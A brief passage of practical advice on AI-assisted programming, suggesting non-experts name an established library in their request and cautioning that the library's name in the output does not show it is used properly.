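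For now, non-experts are better off naming an established library in their request than leaving the choice to the model. They can search the finished program for the library's name, though finding it doesn't show that the program uses the library properly.
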